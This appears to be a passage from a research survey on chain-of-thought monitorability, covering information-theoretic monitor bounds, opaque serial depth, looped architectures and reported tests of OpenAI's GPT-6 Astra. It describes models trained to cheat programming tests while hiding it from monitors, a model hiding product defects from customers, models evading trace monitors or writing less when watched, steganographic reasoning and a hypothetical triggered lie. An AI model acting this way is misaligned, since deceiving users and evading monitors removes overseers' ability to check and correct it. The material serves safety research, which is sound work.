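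Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what this means for a *monitor*, a model that reads traces to detect some property of the output. Let w be that property, for example whether a program cheats its tests, and let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the question. They prove that

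$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(w;z \mid x)} \quad\text{and}\quad I(w;z \mid x) \le I(y;z \mid x)$$

If the trace and the output share no information, reading the trace can't help a monitor judge the output. Shared information isn't enough, though, because a trace might determine a program's variable names without indicating whether the program cheats. A real monitor may also misread a trace that contains the relevant information, or understand it and still misjudge the output.

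Training can destroy the link between a trace and how the answer was reached. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got full marks on mathematics problems for any negative answer, and was also rewarded for satisfying a monitor that read its trace. It learned to write genuine-looking working and then exploit the loophole by giving a negative answer. Adding mutual information to the reward reduced this behaviour.

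In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used the same quantity to repair models after such damage. For n sampled traces on one question, the reward for trace i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log p(y_i \mid x,z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |y_i| is the length of the output. A trace scores well if its output is much more likely after that trace than after the others. If three of four traces lead only to 408 and the fourth only to 398, each of the three scores log(1/0.75) = 0.29 and the fourth scores log 4 = 1.39, before dividing by length. The reward takes no account of whether an answer is right. The method caps the highest scores in each group, which limits this preference for outliers and directs training towards the least informative traces.

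A model could also raise the reward by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase comes to mean that it will cheat. To discourage this, training penalizes changes in the outputs that follow a given trace. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding the cheating from a monitor.

| | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that pass all tests | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
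|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from what the paper calls *replacement*, in which the model wrote different traces that led to honest programs. The higher detection rate suggests that there was also some *revelation*, in which the model behaves the same way but its trace exposes the behaviour. About 17% of all solutions were still cheats, and the monitor missed more than 60% of them.

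A second model had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. Training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before training. In a third experiment, the researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which left out useful reasoning. A language model rated these traces lower for completeness and readability. The method reversed 56% of that drop in ratings and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

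There is only weak evidence that this training makes models use their reasoning more. The researchers counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. On difficult science questions, 41.9% of traces from the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such passage before training, and 43.4% to 45.5% did afterwards, with widely overlapping margins of error. This measure would miss an influence spread thinly over many sentences, like that of the hints in *Thought Branches*. All the repaired models had been damaged on purpose, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger systems.

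### Whether to read traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop calling the tokens in a trace thoughts or reasoning, because the words create false confidence. Training such as R1's rewards a correct answer but doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. Studies that check traces formally often find that the steps don't lead logically to the solution. Developers also train models to write readable traces, which may make the traces more convincing without making them more accurate. A trace's length isn't a reliable measure of effort or difficulty, although researchers often treat it as one.

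DeepSeek presented an "aha moment" in R1's training as a sign that the model had learned to rethink a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that when a person says "aha", something has changed in the person's mind, whereas the model's next pass differs only in having one more token as input. This is a good reason not to assume that the word marks a realization, but it doesn't show that the word is meaningless. The model computed the token from internal vectors for all the preceding text, and these may already have encoded an error or a new approach. Bogdan and colleagues also found that sentences expressing doubt can change the answer a trace reaches.

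*Position* objects to treating traces as a way for users to see how the model reached its answer, but it explicitly exempts research into how the tokens help the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. A token can help the model without playing the role that a reader would infer from its meaning. Pan and colleagues describe something similar in prompts, where worked examples with invalid reasoning can still lead models to correct answers if the examples are relevant and coherent in form.

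Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace isn't sufficient for interpreting a model, and that anyone who bases an interpretation on one should also report a test of the trace's faithfulness. They would still use traces for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava, who titled their paper as a reply to an earlier version of this one, also want several kinds of test. The two groups disagree mainly about how much it proves when a trace doesn't mention a hint.

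A trace can be informative even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, two language models were given unfinished traces from a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and predicted whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. Before any training for mutual information, their balanced accuracy on one benchmark, HarmBench, was 60.5% and 63.8% (chance is 50%). After that training, it was 70.2% and 74.6%. A simple classifier that used the distillation's internal vector for the last token of the trace did better, with 71.4% before the training and 80.2% after, but unlike the two language models, it had been trained on labelled examples.

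## When hard reasoning has to appear in the text

A model can leave a hint out of its trace because nothing forces it to mention one, but it has to write down at least some intermediate results when a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, bases a case for safety monitoring on this constraint. It proposes that automated monitors read the traces of AI agents and flag suspicious behaviour, so that developers can block or investigate it.

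Models often write down bad intentions, in phrases such as "Let's hack", even when the task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues call this a *propensity* to think out loud. They don't consider it robust, because further training could remove it, and so could a model's knowledge that someone is reading. *Necessity* would be a firmer basis, and the argument for it goes like this:

- Between one written token and the next, a model can do only a limited amount of sequential work.
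- Some tasks, including those behind the most severe risks, need more than that.
- On those tasks, part of the work has to pass through the trace.
- People can understand what passes through it.

The claim about the trace follows from the limit and the difficulty of the tasks. The other claims can each fail separately, because a new design can raise the limit, a better model can do more of a task within it, and training can change how a model uses words.

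Traces are also worth monitoring because of how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards only the answer, it shapes the trace indirectly, just as it shapes the model's internal vectors, so Korbak and colleagues describe traces as latent variables in the model's computation. Training often penalises answers that look harmful, but training that rewards only the answer puts no direct pressure on the trace to look innocent.

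*Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader of the trace can detect properties of the model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores it by multiplying the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and raises false alarms on 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. In the paper's tests, the monitor has to work out whether the experimenters changed the prompt, which steps led to a correct answer, or whether the output has some property. Longer traces were easier to monitor. That fits the necessity argument, although a longer text also gives a monitor more chances to find a clue. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the same work, adds that reading traces can be far more effective than watching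 actions and outputs alone.

### How much work fits between two tokens

Layers are a rough unit for sequential work. An attention layer does more in sequence than a simple multiplication, and it's unclear whether small operations such as rescaling should count as layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a finer unit. They treat the model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, a circuit that adds n numbers in pairs has a depth of about log₂ n.

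Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The hidden units then replace any negative sum with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Remove negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

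The total depth is 9, and making the network wider adds little to it. With 1,000 units per hidden layer, each sum takes ten steps instead of two, and the total rises only to 25.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest one. They consider only circuits whose number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Otherwise, a very deep network could count as shallow because an enormous lookup table could list its output for every possible input.

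For the *opaque serial depth*, they mark the points in the computation that a person can read, normally the tokens. If $f^u$ is the function that computes a readable point u from the readable points before it, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\; \text{Depth}(f^u)$$

This is the longest sequential computation the model can do without a readable intermediate step. The table gives upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the length of the text in tokens.

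| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps for the largest model.

The true depths could be much lower than these bounds, since finding the shallowest circuit for a model of this size is probably intractable. An upper bound is still the useful kind for safety, because the model can't do more sequential work than the bound allows. But nobody has matching figures for how much sequential work tasks require. A developer can't look up whether planning a cyberattack takes 5,000 steps or 50,000, so the bound alone doesn't show which tasks are out of reach.

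The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, although its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. The program gave 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than ordinary models. However, the mixture of experts they tested had only 28 layers and fairly small vectors, which may explain part of the difference.

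The differences are larger when a design gives information another path through the model. In this table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the vector size. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts, with T of them | L × T × (log T + log D) |
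| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit set by L, T or D |

A *recurrent network* passes a vector from each token to the next within the same layer, so a path through L layers and T tokens can take up to L + T steps in sequence. With 60 layers and 2,000 tokens, that is up to 2,060 steps, compared with 60 in an ordinary transformer. The number of sequential steps is even harder to bound in a model with memory, because it can store vectors after one query, read them during the next, and keep building on them indefinitely.

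### Continuous thoughts and looped layers

In latent-space reasoning, a model feeds vectors called continuous thoughts back to itself. The standard example is *Coconut*, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024. If Gemma 3 27B worked this way, each pass could contribute about 11,500 steps, so 2,000 continuous thoughts could contain 23 million steps without a readable token. Nobody could follow those steps unless the vectors themselves can be read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that possibility open, since methods like the logit lens, which recovered intermediate values from DeepSeek V3's filler dots, might also work on continuous thoughts.

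*Looped* models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times before choosing each token. Raschka, who writes about language model design, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice per token, so it needs as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers but stores only about half as many layer weights. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation per token. In other designs, the model learns how many loops to give each token, up to a maximum.

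A looped model still has to choose a token at the end of each pass, so it can write an ordinary reasoning trace. Looping multiplies the sequential work between two tokens by a fixed factor, whereas with continuous thoughts that work grows with the length of the reasoning. The factor can be large. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 that loops four layers between two initial and two final ones, so each token passes through 36 layers with eight loops and 260 with 64. The model's accuracy at completing everyday texts levelled off after about eight loops, but more loops improved its results in school mathematics and programming, the kinds of task where models otherwise rely on a trace.

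Developers have reasons to use loops that are unrelated to avoiding text. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka discusses, compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, parameter counts and memory use. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

A model can write a readable trace even if its design doesn't force its reasoning through that trace. The *full-bandwidth transformer*, from August 2026, gives each pass both the latest token and the last layer's vector from the previous position. Its trace looks normal, but the token is no longer the only route for information to get back to the first layer. By the definition above, its opaque serial depth grows with the length of the trace. In a test on mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter version wrote shorter traces with equal or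 better accuracy, but the traces were no longer shorter after it was trained to follow instructions.

Kevin Xu and Issei Sato have compared the two approaches formally. Loops are better at work that splits into parallel parts. In the cup problem, a looped model could merge 1,000 swaps in ten rounds, while a trace that records every arrangement needs 1,000 lines. Sampled tokens are better for *randomised counting* because they introduce chance. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, and we want to know how many of the 1,048,576 settings open it. A model could write out 1,000 random settings, find that 240 work, and estimate a total of about 250,000. A loop without random choices always does the same computation for the same question, so it can't use this method directly. For monitoring, the comparison suggests that reasoning about hard but parallel problems would be the first to disappear from the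 traces of looped models.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used looped layers. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes close to confirming the design, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. In a statement quoted by Raschka, Pachocki himself puts the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers a looped design highly likely but points out that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement.

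The necessity argument still applies to Astra even if the depth has doubled. One pass of double depth allows as much sequential work as two ordinary passes, so a task that used to need thousands of passes would still need a long trace. Kahn's article is more alarming because it describes the final answer as the only text a looped model produces, which would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in continuous thoughts. Astra still writes traces, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies Astra's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and calls this unintentional.

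Several experts Kahn quotes worry more about the precedent than about Astra. If other companies copy the design and add more loops, the limit could rise until it no longer matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". A ceiling on opaque serial depth could be one, since a company could compute that depth without revealing the model's weights.

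### What models can do without a trace

Training can also enable a model to do more within a fixed limit, without any change to its design. *No-CoT ability* is how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately. In Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic test, accuracy without a trace was roughly 23% for GPT-5.2 and almost 100% for GPT-5.5, so a monitor could not rely on GPT-5.5's traces to show the intermediate results of such calculations.

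On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what drives this ability, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues. One factor is the *perplexity* of the base model, meaning the model before any training in reasoning or following instructions. For a text of T tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

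where $w_t$ is the token at position t. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. The study found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace. Lowering perplexity is the whole aim of training a base model, so no-CoT ability grows as a by-product of ordinary progress.

In a December post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with the length of task, in human working time, that a model can do without a trace, and asked all leading developers to publish this relationship for their models. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity is the cause, since models that predict text better also tend to be larger and newer.

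Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a trace. In September, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak had attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than architecture, according to Gizmodo. Both statements can be true, because architecture can affect this ability in general without accounting for much of the change in Astra. But the study makes it harder to treat architecture as irrelevant.

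Developers could partly counteract the trend by using smaller models with longer traces. Inc. Russia, reporting on the November study, mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation to run, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions.

Korbak and colleagues accept that fewer tasks will require a trace as no-CoT ability grows, but their argument requires only that the dangerous tasks still do. They think this is likely for plans that require foresight and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer some theoretical support by showing that, if widely held conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve a general form of planning in which each action changes the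 situation for the next. Like the theorems about tracking cups, this result doesn't give the length at which a real plan becomes too hard without a trace. Other harmful actions may need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely give AI systems access to important decisions.

A more direct challenge comes from the tests of Astra, where some of its successful attacks in simulations contained no reasoning tokens, only *tool calls*, the commands an agent sends to other software. OpenAI reported this even for the highest reasoning settings, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. One explanation is that each action was easy enough to choose in a single pass. Another is that the commands and their results served as the trace. The model reads them in the next pass just as it would read written reasoning, so an agent can build a long chain of dependent steps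 by acting. Because each pass can do only so much sequential work, a long computation has to produce tokens of some kind. Those tokens can be outside the part of the text set aside for reasoning, so a monitor has to read the actions as well.

### Whether the words keep their meaning

A model could in principle write its intermediate results in words that don't carry their usual meanings. Korbak and colleagues consider this unlikely by default, because the model first learned to use words by predicting human text. They call the resulting tendency to use words in their usual sense a natural-language prior.

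Reinforcement learning can weaken that tendency. A reward for right answers does nothing to keep traces readable, and Korbak and colleagues cite older experiments in which such training made models drift away from ordinary English. DeepSeek had to train R1 further to make its traces readable. Developers also change traces directly when they reward short or inoffensive ones, and can change them indirectly by rewarding pleasant-looking answers, since the same weights produce both answer and trace.

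Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether text is still readable. One is to test whether people or other models can use it to answer questions about the computation. The other is to look at how the model was trained. Text that a model learned to write mainly by imitating people is probably still meaningful, but less so the more the model is trained with other rewards. They judge that training in reasoning has so far shaped traces less than the initial training on human text has.

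Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide readability into *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For 17 × 24, the trace "340 + 68 = 408" is legible and covers most of the work, while "It's 408" is just as legible but covers none of it. A language model can grade both properties from a fixed prompt, so they are easy to track across model versions. However, the grader can miss a private code, because coded text may look clear and complete.

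Hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text is called *steganography*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can do this undetectably, and they expect that training a model to do it would eventually work. There is no evidence that ordinary training has produced it. In the system card (safety report) for its model Astra, OpenAI writes that it has seen no such hidden reasoning. The best support for the necessity argument comes from a 2025 study led by Emmons, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise. In that study, models struggled to evade a monitor while doing tasks that they could do well only with a trace.

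Even a readable trace can mislead the reader. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor for GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the cases in which the other model had broken the rules when given only the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full trace, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result. The trace may have supplied plausible excuses, or two models from the same family may miss the same things. This single comparison goes against the earlier finding that traces help monitors, but it is a reason to test each monitor with and without the trace.

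### How far models can alter their traces

A model that can change its trace on purpose could use that ability to hide something. In March 2026, OpenAI reported tests of this ability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. The share of traces that followed the instruction, called *controllability*, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% among the leading models of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the highest score as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's range presumably leaves out because the model dates from early 2025. The models were much better at following instructions about their answers, with scores between 37.8% and 69.3%.

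Larger open-weight models had slightly more control over their traces. Control fell as traces grew longer, and in one 7-billion-parameter model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most about four points. OpenAI found the low controllability reassuring but warned that it didn't know the cause or whether it would last.

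It didn't stay that way. According to Financial Express, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the following scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that follow the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the range from March because they cover a single band of lengths, and controllability depends on length. Within that band, the increase over GPT-5.5 Thinking is about 36-fold.

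The November study links such increases to reinforcement learning and to training on text that other models wrote. In the March experiment, reinforcement learning reduced controllability, but that experiment followed one small model through training on mathematics alone. The November summary reports only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so the two results may be compatible. The effect may well depend on what the training rewards.

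Following an instruction about style is also very different from concealing a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. Other tests of Astra are more worrying because it sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew about the monitor, and its monitorability fell further when researchers told it to evade monitoring. Some of the decline doesn't depend on such instructions. The system card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Raschka links the decline mostly to shorter and less informative traces.

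OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. A less monitorable model therefore doesn't necessarily behave worse, but developers do have one fewer way to check its behavior. OpenAI's report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

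### Where the argument still holds

Even given these results, an ordinary transformer, or one with a small fixed number of loops, still has to use tokens for any computation too long for one pass. Writing less, as Astra does, works only on tasks that don't need the extra text. OpenAI interprets its own tests this way, concluding that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

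The guarantee covers the long computation but not a short decision about what to do with its result. Suppose a model has to track five cups through 1,000 swaps and has learned to report a false arrangement whenever a certain name appears in the question. It still has to write down intermediate arrangements, and these can all be correct. Noticing the name and exchanging two letters at the end takes few enough steps to fit easily within its layers. A monitor could catch this lie by comparing the answer with the last line of the trace. In a long software project, a decision to leave one weakness unrepaired might take just as few steps, and the monitor would have nothing to compare it with. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, a trace may contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's vectors.

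If a model can plan and carry out a harmful action without writing out its reasoning, a clean trace is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't do so. A clean trace is much stronger evidence if tests show that the model fails at such plans without writing, provided that the monitor also reads the tool calls. The tests must be repeated for each new model, because no-CoT ability rises even when the design stays the same. Extra training of the kind that Anwar and colleagues propose can make traces more informative by making the model more likely to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't change what the model can do without writing.

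The necessity argument no longer applies to a model that uses continuous thoughts, recurrence from token to token, or a lasting memory of unreadable vectors, however fluent its traces are. Monitoring would then rest on the model's propensity to reason in text, or on methods for reading internal vectors. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to weigh this before they adopt such a design and to document the decision if they release the model. The program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only the architecture, so a developer can calculate a bound on opaque serial depth before training.
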